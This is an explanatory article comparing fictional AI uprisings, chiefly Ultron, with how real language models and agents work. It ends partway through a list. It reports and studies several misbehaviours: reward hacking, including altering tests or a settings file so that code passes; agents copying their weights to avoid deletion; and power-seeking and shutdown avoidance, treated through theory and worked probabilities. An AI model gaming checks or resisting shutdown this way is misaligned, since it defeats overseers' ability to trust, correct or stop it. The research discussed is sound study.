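# AI uprisings in fiction compared with real AI

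## Ultron and the terms needed to compare him with real AI

Ultron is a robot villain in the comic books of the American publisher Marvel. The writer Roy Thomas and the artist John Buscema introduced him in 1968 in *The Avengers*, a series about a team of superheroes, and the 2015 film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* brought him to a much larger audience. His story is one of the best-known versions of the uprising plot, in which an artificial mind turns against humanity. It is convenient to compare with real AI because it has nearly everything people associate with an AI uprising: a machine that becomes conscious without anyone planning it, attacks its maker, improves itself, escapes and returns with an army.

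### The comics

Thomas and Buscema introduced Ultron in stages. Issue 54 (July 1968) shows only a hooded figure, the Crimson Cowl. Issue 55 reveals a robot who calls himself Ultron-5, and issue 58 (November 1968) shows his origin in a flashback. Clough summarises the scene in *Ultron Retrospective Part 2*. Hank Pym, a scientist and founding member of the Avengers, is tinkering with an experimental robot when it starts to talk before he has activated it. It talks like an infant at first, but its speech advances quickly. It takes Pym for its father and attacks him. Pym compares it to "a living, mechanized Oedipus complex". The robot then hypnotises him into leaving the house for good and forgetting why.

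According to Marvel's character profile, *Ultron In Comics Full Report*, Ultron later returned to the empty laboratory and completely rebuilt himself four times. The "5" in "Ultron-5" therefore includes the original machine, a crude torso on tank treads with spindly arms.

The 1968 comics barely explain why Ultron hates Pym. Black Gate's *The Secret Origin of Ultron* notes that the robot turns itself on "for reasons never explained", and Marvel's profile calls the hatred irrational. Thomas had borrowed the outline of the story from a 1951 comic in which a robot named Makino kills the scientist who built it. 50 Year Old Comics' *Avengers #58 (November, 1968)* (2018) observes that Thomas's own contribution was to make the robot's creator one of the heroes, which turned a monster story into a story about family conflict.

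The explanation most readers know today is that Pym modelled the robot's mind on his own brain patterns, so Ultron inherited his intellect and instability but not his conscience. Marvel's *How Hank Pym Merged with Ultron* (2025) places this detail in issue 58, which seems to be wrong. In Clough's summary of that issue, the only brain patterns belong to another character, Wonder Man, and Ultron uses them to build the Vision, an android he sends against the Avengers. According to Tom Brevoort, who worked on the later storyline "Ultron Unlimited", the idea arose there. In *The Good Stuff* (2007), he recalls that he and the writer Kurt Busiek "latched onto" it and that nobody had made the connection before. Earth's Mightiest Blog's *AVENGERS #434-437/#0, 19-22 (1999)* dates the storyline to 1999. So Ultron had no worked-out motive for about thirty years, and the one the writers then gave him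 came from a human being.

"Ultron Unlimited" also raised the scale. Ultron uses an army of duplicates to wipe out the population of Slorenia, an invented Baltic country. By then he could move his consciousness between bodies, and since his sixth version he had built himself out of adamantium, a fictional metal that is nearly indestructible. Two of his creations, the Vision and his robot bride Jocasta, defect to the Avengers. One later version, Ultron-12, repents and tries to make amends.

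The 2013 comic *Age of Ultron*, a ten-issue series by Brian Michael Bendis, opens after Ultron has conquered the Earth. His machines hunt down anyone who will not submit, and a few surviving heroes hide in the ruins. Wolverine travels back in time and kills Pym before he can build the robot, but the world that results is worse. Wolverine then goes back again and stops himself, and Pym instead builds Ultron with a hidden program that later destroys the robot. In *Avengers*, a 2015 essay in Philosophy Now, Ventura takes the moral to be that technological progress is treacherous but the alternative is even worse. The 2015 film used the comic's title but very little of its plot.

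### The film and the 2026 series

In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, written and directed by Joss Whedon, Ultron is made by Tony Stark, the industrialist who fights as Iron Man, instead of Hank Pym. Part of the reason was that another director, Edgar Wright, already had Pym for a different film, as Whedon said in ComicBook.com's *Joss Whedon Explains Why Hank Pym Isn't In Avengers*. The motive changed with the maker, as Stark wants a global defence program that would make the Avengers unnecessary. He and the scientist Bruce Banner find an artificial intelligence inside an alien gem and use it to complete the program, which they call Ultron.

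Ultron wakes while nobody is watching and within minutes concludes that saving the Earth means getting rid of humanity. He overpowers J.A.R.V.I.S., Stark's AI assistant, then walks into a party in a half-built robot body and attacks the guests. When the Avengers smash that body, he escapes through the internet. At an abandoned base in the fictional country of Sokovia, he builds a better body and a force of drones, then seeks rarer materials and a body of synthetic tissue. The Avengers steal the synthetic body and load J.A.R.V.I.S. into it, creating the Vision. Ultron's final plan is to cause a global extinction by lifting part of a city into the sky and dropping it. The heroes break up the falling city, and the Vision destroys the last drone.

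The film thus replaces the hostile son with a system that takes an assigned goal to a conclusion its makers find monstrous. The change is incomplete, and Ventura describes the film's Ultron as insane and unstable as well as highly evolved. Still, this version comes closest to the arguments AI researchers have about goals.

Ultron also has a large part in *VisionQuest*, an eight-episode Disney+ series about the Vision. The Walt Disney Company's *Marvel Television's 'VisionQuest'* gives the premiere date as October 13, 2026. It explains that the Vision secretly kept a backup of Ultron after the events of the film. Ultron, again played by James Spader, has been a prisoner in the Vision's head ever since and has developed a taste for art and culture. The finale also revises Ultron's origin. Laughing Place's *The Unexpected Origins of AI Come Back to Haunt Vision* recounts that two human researchers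 had used their own minds to create the underlying AI, and that this allowed it to feel. Brevoort and Busiek had a similar idea in 1999.

This time Ultron acts out of grief. He believes that Jocasta has been murdered, and he sends a swarm of tiny robots towards London to take over the minds of everyone there, according to GamesRadar+'s *VisionQuest's UltraVision sitcom sequence marks the perfect conclusion to the WandaVision trilogy*. The Vision draws him into an imaginary sitcom and pleads with him, and Ultron triggers the swarm's kill switch himself. He survives in a few stray robots, undecided whether to visit art galleries or burn them down, according to GamesRadar+'s *VisionQuest episode 8 ending explained*. SlashFilm's *VisionQuest's Finale Finally Pays Off A Story Marvel Started* reads the ending as a hint that he can be redeemed.

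### The parts of the plot

The motive changes across these versions from hatred to duty to grief, but much of the plot stays the same. That shared plot has six parts, and each raises a different question about real systems.

| Part | The 1968 comics | The 2015 film | Question about real AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hatred of Pym, then of humanity | A peacekeeping task turned into a reason for extinction | Do systems pursue ends that their makers would reject? |
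| Awakening | The robot talks before Pym activates it | The program becomes sentient unexpectedly | What can a model work out about its own situation, and does it resist being switched off? |
| Self-improvement | Four complete rebuilds | A series of stronger bodies | Can AI speed up the making of better AI? |
| Escape | Ultron drives Pym out and makes him forget | Ultron leaves through the internet | Can a system get out of the computers it runs on, or copy itself to others? |
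| Physical force | Shock blasts, later a hydrogen bomb | Drones and a falling city | What could a system do in the physical world, and with whose help? |
| War | Ultron's team of villains against the Avengers | A robot army against the Avengers | Would humans and machines form two sides at all? |

Researchers describe several of these parts with terms more precise than the language of revolt. Misalignment means that a system, with or without hatred, pursues ends or uses means that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An instrumental subgoal is something useful for almost any final goal, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, so a system might seek it without valuing it for its own sake. Situational awareness is a model's usable knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as recognising that it is probably in a test. It does not imply that the model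 has feelings. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed it up further. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter.

In the film the six parts form a chain. Ultron wakes, waking gives him a purpose, and the purpose leads to everything else. Real systems might not follow the same order, and one part might not lead to the next. A system with no inner life could still cause harm by pursuing the wrong goal. A system could help design its successor without ever leaving its developer's computers. People could lose control without a war, for example by handing over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. So evidence for one part of the plot is not necessarily evidence for the others.

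### What a frontier AI system is

The AI industry calls the most capable systems at a given time "frontier" systems. In late 2026 the core of such a system is usually a large language model, a neural network that works by predicting text. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on all the tokens so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many models also handle images and sound in a similar way.

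The probabilities depend on the model's weights, many billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers set these weights through training, not by hand. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, they run the model over a vast body of text and score each prediction. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was 0.5 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01, so confident mistakes incur large penalties. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns a great deal of usable grammar, fact, computer code and argument, because all of these help to predict text.

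After pretraining, a model continues documents but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To make it do so more reliably, developers post-train it on examples of good answers, people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or code that has to pass a test. On the checkable tasks, the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. This can cause reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a model might alter a test so that broken code passes.

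Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop, managed by another program. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request for an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hours, without a person approving each step. An agent's reach depends heavily on this program and on the passwords and permissions people have given the agent.

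Ultron, by contrast, is one individual with a continuous memory, and he changes as he lives. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Anything it "learns" in a conversation is lost when the session ends, unless the text of the conversation is kept or the surrounding program saves notes. The same weights can also run in thousands of separate sessions at once, one fixing software while another helps with a tax form, and these sessions share no memory unless something connects them. This differs from Ultron's later comics, in which his single mind controls hundreds of bodies.

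The contrast is not complete, because developers do give agents long-term memory and let them exchange messages, and a group of connected agents may behave in ways that no single session would. But claims about real AI often need to distinguish two events that the film combines when Ultron vanishes into the internet. If an agent breaks out of its assigned environment, only that run has escaped, and its operator can often end it by cutting off access to the model. If someone copies the weights, whoever has the copy and enough hardware can run the model indefinitely.

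The later comics derive Ultron's mind from one troubled man, whereas a language model is pretrained on the writing of an enormous number of people. Post-training then selects and reshapes some of the resulting behaviour. A model can write in the voice of a resentful son or a patient librarian, but neither voice alone determines what the system will do when it has tools and a task.

### What different kinds of evidence can support

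Claims about AI uprisings rest on very different kinds of evidence, and much of the disagreement comes from treating those kinds as interchangeable. One such claim is that an AI agent would copy its own weights to an outside computer to avoid deletion.

Researchers can test this by telling an agent that its operators plan to replace it, leaving a copy of some weights within reach, and counting how often it takes them. If it does so in 5 runs out of 100, the test shows that the behaviour is possible for that model under those conditions. The rate in ordinary use could be different, because the researchers chose the threat and the opportunity. A model with situational awareness may also behave better because the scene looks like a test, or worse because it looks like the opening of a story.

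An incident on real systems is stronger evidence in one respect, because nobody arranged it to get that result. A single confirmed case shows that such things can happen, but it is little evidence of how often they happen unless someone also knows how many runs passed without trouble. The cause can also be hard to establish, and often only the company that built the system has full records. Sometimes a test becomes an incident, as when an agent leaves a badly sealed test environment and reaches someone else's computers. The damage is then real, even if the task was artificial.

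Theoretical arguments can apply to systems that do not exist yet. The argument from instrumental subgoals is roughly that a system can achieve more of almost any long-term goal if it keeps running, so a capable planner will tend to avoid being switched off unless something in its goals or training outweighs that incentive. Even if this reasoning is sound, it may not apply to a given model, which might have no stable long-term goal. Whether training produces such goals is an empirical question.

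Forecasts are weaker evidence about the world than the other three, although they're often the most quotable. A survey in which experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 10 per cent measures what those experts believe. Its weight as evidence depends on how precisely the question was worded, how well the forecasters have done on similar questions, and whether they had better evidence than the tests, incidents and arguments available to everyone.

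## How fiction sets machines against biological life

Stories about artificial minds are far older than stories about wars with them. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* starts with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus forges golden handmaidens to help him in his workshop. Its next example is Talos, a bronze giant who guards Crete in a later Greek epic. Nobody expects them to replace humanity, an idea that became much easier to imagine after 1859, when Charles Darwin gave writers a theory in which one kind of creature displaces another.

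### Four ways to start the conflict

Since then, writers have mostly cast the machines as humanity's successors, slaves, children or guardians. The role affects what the machines want and how much people are to blame.

The earliest version casts machines as humanity's successors. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He described machines as mechanical life that was evolving much faster than animals and might one day become the dominant species. Humans would then live under them roughly as horses and dogs live under us. Butler's machines don't need to become conscious or resent anyone to take over, because people willingly improve them for their usefulness. He developed the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people have destroyed most of their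 machines for fear of being overtaken. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant the idea. Some reviewers thought he was mocking Darwin, and he complained about this in the second edition.

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place thousands of years after a similar purge, the Butlerian Jihad, whose name is probably a nod to Butler. It left behind a religious ban on machines that think like people. A character in the novel says that people had handed their thinking over to machines, which allowed other people with machines to enslave them. Later prequels by other writers instead describe the Jihad as a war against robot overlords. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), humanity has lost a war against the machines themselves, which keep people in a simulated world and draw energy from their bodies. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, points out that the film's machine also works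 as a metaphor for an economic and cultural system that forces everyone to conform.

The slave revolt comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. A factory sells artificial workers all over the world, and they rise up and kill every human except one. Goode calls it the first science fiction story about a machine rebellion. It also introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. The factory makes its robots from a synthetic living substance, not metal, so they have more in common with genetically engineered people than with Ultron. The play that established the machine uprising therefore hardly separates machines from biological life. It is also not much use as a forecast about computers if it is read as a parable about exploited workers. As Goode notes, the play spoke to the industrial conflicts of its time, and audiences often take such stories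 as parables about society.

In the third framing, the creation turns on its parent. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the usual model, although its creature is made of flesh. The quarrel is between one maker and one creation, so the writer needs a further reason for it to spread to the rest of humanity. In *Blade Runner* (1982), a manufactured human called Roy Batty tracks down his designer and asks for a longer life. Batty kills the designer when he learns that this is impossible, but he has no plan to exterminate anyone else.

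Guardian machines are the most relevant to current arguments about AI, because they start from a task that people gave them. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles so that human error or panic can't start a war, and the designers make sure that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus ends war as they wanted, but by linking up with its Soviet counterpart and using the missiles to force both governments to obey. It announces that it will run the world for humanity's own good.

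Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films, begins in a similar position but has a different motive. Goode describes it as trying to exterminate humanity to preserve itself. In the second film, it attacks after its operators try to shut it down.

HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is only loosely a guardian. Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, explains that HAL was built to report information accurately and then ordered to hide the mission's real purpose from the crew. He begins to make mistakes, and when the astronauts discuss disconnecting him, he starts killing them. HAL is not hostile to humanity in general, and orders that required less secrecy might have prevented the deaths.

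Ultron combines all four framings, especially in the 2015 film. He is a guardian whose peacekeeping task leads him to plan an extinction, and an angry son who cuts off an arms dealer's arm for comparing him to Tony Stark. He quotes a song from *Pinocchio* about a puppet without strings, which suggests a freed slave, and he fits the successor framing because he expects metal to be the only thing left living on Earth. This mix makes him a complex villain but a confusing model of what might go wrong. The risk of a slave revolt is a reason to treat the machines better, while the risk of a tyrannical guardian is a reason to define its task more carefully and keep the means to stop it. Neither remedy would help much against Butler's successors, who win because people find them useful.

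### Why dominance comes with uprising

Uprising is only one of the things people fear from intelligent machines. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fictional and nonfictional, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
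| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI that turns against us |

Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope to its fear, which is easiest to see in the last pair. A machine that can defeat its owner's enemies could also seriously endanger its owner, and the only difference is who controls it. Goode makes much the same point about the stories he discusses, in which the machine is a mortal threat because people designed it to exceed human powers. Colossus and Skynet both begin as weapons systems. Stark's program is supposed to defend the whole world, a more generous aim, but it still requires something that can overpower anyone.

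The pairs overlap. The humans in *R.U.R.* mainly want ease, and they get an uprising as well as obsolescence. Governments in the play also arm robots as soldiers, so the robots already know how to fight when they revolt. The machines that Butler expected to succeed humans would fit better under obsolescence, even though his letter ends by calling for war on them.

### What the machines do wrong

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), of Google DeepMind and Princeton University, tried to count how often each kind of failure occurs in fiction. Their main aim in *SciFi-Benchmark* was to build a test of whether AI systems would choose better than fictional ones. They asked a large language model to list works in which a robot or AI behaves well or badly, which produced 824 titles after several rounds. For each title, the model listed the moments when a machine makes a decision and described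 the situation and what the machine did. A language model also labelled the reasons behind the bad decisions. The resulting tally covers 13,058 moments from 783 works.

| Reason for the bad decision | Share |
|---|---|
| Misreading its instructions | 14.8% |
| Utilitarian calculation | 14.6% |
| Goals that conflict | 11.9% |
| Poor judgement of risk | 11.3% |
| Reaching a wrong conclusion | 5.9% |
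| Protecting itself | 5.1% |
| No common sense | 3.7% |
| No empathy | 0.5% |
| Behaviour that emerged unplanned | 0.4% |
| Seeking a strategic advantage | 0.3% |

"Utilitarian calculation" here means sacrificing some people for a supposedly greater good, as when the computer in Andy Weir's novel *Artemis* cuts off life support to the mining areas to save the rest of a habitat. The first three reasons account for 41.3 per cent, about eight times the share of self-preservation. Hatred and revenge are not among the ten. On these numbers, the typical fictional machine is closer to HAL or Colossus than to the Ultron of 1968.

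The numbers are shaky, however, because the model relied entirely on what it had learned about each story in training and was not given the text or film. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that it got Skynet's motive wrong, giving a calculation about the planet's future instead of self-defence. If such mistakes are common, the figure in the table's second row is too high and the one in the sixth is too low. For a moment from *Surrogates*, a film in which people steer robot bodies by remote control, the model attributes the decision to cut into traffic to the robot, though it was presumably made by the man steering it.

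The list of titles has problems too. It includes Ursula K. Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, which has no robots. Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* appears twice, once with its title misspelled. The list also includes 95 nonfiction books, so some of the "moments" come from discussions of real software, such as programs that predict whether an offender will commit another crime.

Some of the labels overlap, so even a perfect reader would have trouble choosing between them. The Ultron of the 2015 film could count as misreading his task, making a utilitarian calculation or reaching a wrong conclusion. The tally also gives a bad manoeuvre in traffic the same weight as a nuclear war. The ten reasons add up to only 68.5 per cent, and since the tenth accounts for 0.3 per cent, the remainder must consist of many rare labels, moments with no label, or both. The table is reasonable evidence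 that fictional machines often go wrong without malice, but weak evidence for the exact order of the reasons.

Sermanet and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that misread orders are a poor guide to how modern AI fails. They had three people judge possible actions in 51 situations from six works. Where all three agreed, the fictional machines' choices matched their judgement 21.2 per cent of the time, and those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched it 79.4 per cent of the time. But the model was only tested on judging whether actions were desirable, in scenes from stories already covered in its training data. Recognising that a nuclear strike is a bad idea is much easier than carrying out a long, ambiguous task as the person who set it intended.

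### Loyal machines and justified rebels

Rebellion is also less common in films than the famous examples suggest. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) examined 108 robots from 134 films and television programmes. Of the 59 that work as servants or assistants, 49 remain considerably loyal to their owners. The way the robots were sorted may explain part of this, because those that leave their service during the story are counted separately as "Freedman", a category that makes up 15 per cent of the sample.

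The sample has other limits. *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most highly rated science fiction films on IMDb, but Saffari and colleagues only required a score above 5 out of 10. Nearly all the titles are in English, and most come from the United States and Western Europe. The sample includes almost no Japanese animation, which has a long history of friendly robots. It includes F.R.I.D.A.Y., Stark's helpful AI assistant in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, but leaves out Ultron himself.

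Isaac Asimov, the best-known writer of loyal machines, disliked robot-revolt stories and called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". His robots obey three laws. A robot may not harm a human or allow harm through inaction, it must obey orders unless this breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless this breaks the first or second.

In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. They give the order casually, which weakens the second law, to obey humans. The robot is expensive, so its builders have strengthened the third law, to protect itself. At a certain distance from the pool the two laws balance, and the robot walks in circles. One of the men frees it by putting himself in danger, which triggers the first law, to protect humans. The story is a puzzle about badly weighted instructions and has no villain. Dihal remarks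 in the University of Cambridge article that Asimov needed the laws to fail because flawless ones would have left him with nothing to write about.

Asimov also wrote a gentle version of the *Colossus* story, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which four supercomputers run the world economy and seem to be making small mistakes. The mistakes turn out to be deliberate. The computers expect humanity to suffer without them, so they are quietly removing their opponents from influence. Humans have lost control of their future, and Asimov's heroine thinks this is wonderful. The 2004 film *I, Robot*, loosely based on his stories, turns nearly the same premise into an uprising, in which a central computer called VIKI reasons similarly and seizes a city with an army of robots.

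Marvel also has stories in which machines side with humans. The Vision, whom Ultron built as a weapon, has spent most of his history as a hero. In *Avengers A.I.*, a comic series that ran for twelve issues in 2013 and 2014, the virus Pym used to destroy Ultron evolves into a society of artificial minds. One of them, Dimitrios, wants to exterminate humanity, and another, Alexis, joins the Vision and Pym to oppose him. At the end, the Avengers promise to respect all forms of life and leave the artificial society in peace.

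In other stories, the machines rebel with good reason. In the series *Westworld*, visitors to a theme park use lifelike robots to act out violent fantasies, including sexual violence, until some fight back. *The Animatrix* (2003), a set of short films accompanying *The Matrix*, shows humans denying robots any rights and then attacking the country the robots have founded. Saffari and colleagues note that screenwriters use the abuse of robots as a metaphor for racism, xenophobia and class divisions. These stories are hard to treat simply as warnings about machines, since the people are often the ones behaving badly. In *Her* (2013), the AI outgrows the man who loves her and leaves peacefully.

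### A face, a voice and a grudge

Many fictional machines are loyal, confused or justified, but the vengeful robot is still familiar, partly because audiences immediately understand a machine with a human motive. Altmeyer and colleagues review psychological research on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to nonhuman things. In a 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched simple shapes move around described them as characters in a story. According to the theory Altmeyer and colleagues rely on, people use their own experience as a template for anything whose workings they can't see.

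A face and a voice help for the same reason. Saffari and colleagues found that 68 of the 74 humanoid robots in their sample interact with people at an almost human level, and they argue that speech gives an artificial character an identity and a personality. Nearly all the humanoids have moving mechanical faces, whereas real robots often have a flat screen or a rigid shell. A red light and a calm voice are enough for HAL.

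The grudge is useful to the plot because a villain who hates the hero will seek him out, explain himself and react to what the hero does. Ultron walks into the Avengers' party and makes a speech because the audience has to meet him. He gains nothing practical by it, and a machine that really wanted to destroy humanity would do better to stay hidden. A program that gets drug doses slightly wrong in thousands of hospitals could kill more people than most robot villains, yet nobody could confront it, and there might be no single moment at which it turned bad. Goode finds such a tipping point in all the stories he discusses, whether the machines attack people or just lose interest in them.

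Commercial pressure adds to this tendency. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that the need to sell interesting experiences probably shapes science fiction, which may draw attention away from the more mundane problems real robots could cause.

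## Motives for turning against people

Fictional machines mostly turn on people for one of three reasons. The Ultron of 1968 hates them, the Ultron of 2015 takes an order to keep the peace too far, and Skynet defends itself when its operators try to shut it down. People who study AI risk take the last two much more seriously than the first. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) looked back on almost a decade of research into arguments about superintelligent machines and concluded that nearly every careful writer on the subject rejects the robot uprising. These writers regard spontaneous hostility as a human trait that people project onto machines. They worry instead about indifference, where a system harms people because nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

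### Intelligence and goals

This worry usually starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A highly intelligent machine might therefore have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi.

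Bostrom allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which minds are possible, not which are likely or how hard it would be to give a machine the goal its designers want.

Bostrom argues that a system might plan superbly without understanding moral facts, even if such facts exist and fully understanding them would move anyone to act. This is his reply to the objection that a truly intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. Armstrong, in *General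 Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist both in theory and as physical machines.

The argument that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal is a good reply to anyone who expects intelligence to bring wisdom, but we can't learn much from it about the machines people actually build. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with human-like values. This is less obvious for language models, because they learn from human writing and nobody programs a single final goal into them. They could still end up with strange aims, but an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand is no longer the natural example.

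The thesis also does not rule out a machine that hates people. Bostrom suggests that a mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although the copying could also corrupt them. This would fit the Ultron modelled on Hank Pym's brain patterns much better than it would fit a language model.

### Why almost any goal could lead to self-defence

Skynet's motive has a stronger theoretical basis. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources, improve themselves and prevent changes to their goals. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

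His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches it off, it will play no more games, so by its own standard letting that happen is a very bad move, even though it does not fear death or resent its owner. Extra hardware would help it play better, so it has a reason to take some, and nothing in its goal makes it care who owns the hardware.

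Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably pursue the same instrumental subgoals. His list is close to Omohundro's, but he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it. He also thinks that a program might not try to preserve any particular copy of itself, as long as something with the same goals carries on. Ultron in the later comics, who moves from body to body, is quite realistic in this respect.

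Even a modest goal could lead an AI to seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check that there really are 32, as long as each check brings some small benefit and sacrifices nothing that matters to its goal. He adds that an agent might have no reason to expand if it lacked the technology to use extra resources efficiently, and that competition with equally powerful agents would complicate the analysis.

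The argument depends on an agent that pursues a fairly stable goal. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to develop such goals, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Bostrom is less sure that the pressure to be consistent is always strong. An agent that rarely meets anyone ready to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

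### A worked example

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the argument into mathematics. They asked which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent might have. Their theorems cover complicated environments, but a small example shows the main idea.

Suppose an agent can either allow itself to be shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. Its goal gives each of the ten outcomes a value. If these values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome has the same chance of being the best, so:

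P(staying on is best) = 9/10 = 90%

If an agent that stays on can reach n outcomes, the chance that one of them has the highest value is n/(n + 1), or 99 per cent for 99 outcomes. The distribution of values does not matter. Assigning any ten different values to shutdown and nine other outcomes in every possible order puts the highest value on shutdown in exactly one tenth of the orders. Turner and colleagues use the same kind of rearrangement in their proofs.

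Turner and colleagues define power roughly as the value an agent can expect to achieve, averaged over a range of possible goals. If the values in the example are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 for shutdown and 0.9 for the best of the nine alternatives. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power, and it is also the better choice for most goals. But the move that brings more power is not always best for most goals. They also describe a small environment in which it is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

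They apply the theory to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. A player who dies immediately is stuck on one final screen, while one who survives can still reach thousands of different situations. Dying at once is therefore a mistake for most goals that could be defined over those situations, including goals unrelated to the usual score.

The 90 per cent figure rests on two assumptions that may not hold for a trained model. The first is that the agent always makes the best choice. Turner and colleagues warn that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks a system can see only part of its environment. The second is that the goal is random, but developers try to choose what they train for.

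Changing the second assumption makes a large difference. Suppose that training fixes the value of accepting shutdown at 0.95 and leaves the values of the nine alternatives random between 0 and 1. Staying on is then best only if at least one of the nine is above 0.95, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. With 99 alternatives, the probability is more than 99 per cent. So developers could train an agent to accept shutdown, but in this simple model a fixed preference for accepting it becomes less reliable as the agent gets more options.

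Some critics think the worry comes from attributing human instincts to machines. Turner and colleagues cite the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Steven Pinker as examples. The theorem answers that criticism well because it does not assume any instincts. It is a weaker answer to doubts that training produces agents with stable goals at all, and Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. An agent working on a task for several days has more reason to keep itself running than a model that answers a question and stops. Experiments on shutdown and blackmail, which relate to the question of self-awareness, test how such agents behave.

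### Where a real system gets its aims

A programmer would have to write a chess robot's goal into it. A language model's aims, as far as it has any, come from being trained to predict text, from being rewarded for some responses over others, and from the instructions it is given.

A model that learns to predict text can imitate many motives without necessarily adopting any of them. Training with rewards then makes some kinds of output more likely. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, rather than something the model wants. A model that gets high scores for code that passes tests might have learned to write good code, to make tests pass by any means, or some mixture of these, and the scores alone may not be enough to tell which.

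Instructions give a model a more specific aim for one session. Developers usually provide standing instructions, and the user adds a request. The model follows them because training has made it likely to, so an instruction can fail if training has also strengthened a conflicting habit.

The 2015 Ultron is a less direct warning than he first appears. His story resembles the problem of misspecified objectives, in which people give a system a goal or measure that leaves out something they care about. If a program measured peace only by counting acts of violence, a world without people would get a perfect score. But a current language model would almost certainly not interpret a request for world peace this way. Even the older Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers usually matched human judgments about what fictional machines should have done.

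An agent can know what someone meant and still not act on it. Suppose a manager asks an agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and it closes them all without answering any. It may have misunderstood the request, in which case a clearer instruction would probably help. Or perhaps it could have explained that the manager wanted the customers' problems solved, but closed the complaints anyway because training had strengthened that sort of shortcut. A clearer instruction might then change nothing. Ultron is like the agent in the second case, since he hears the Avengers' objections and carries on.

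### Reward hacking against instructions

Omohundro described a simple version of reward hacking in his 2008 lecture. A chess robot might keep a count of the games it has won. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and increase the count directly.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied how language models learn something similar. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained four openly available models on programming problems. They removed the easy problems and deliberately left three ways to cheat. One was to change the test results by putting code in a settings file that the testing program loads before it runs the tests. In one set of runs, the researchers described the tricks in the prompt and told the models not to use them.

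The training then worked roughly like this:

1. The model wrote several attempts at the same problem, and a program tested each one. Passing the tests was worth four times as much as laying out the reasoning in the right format.
2. Because the problems were hard, honest attempts often failed. An attempt that used one of the tricks could pass without solving anything.
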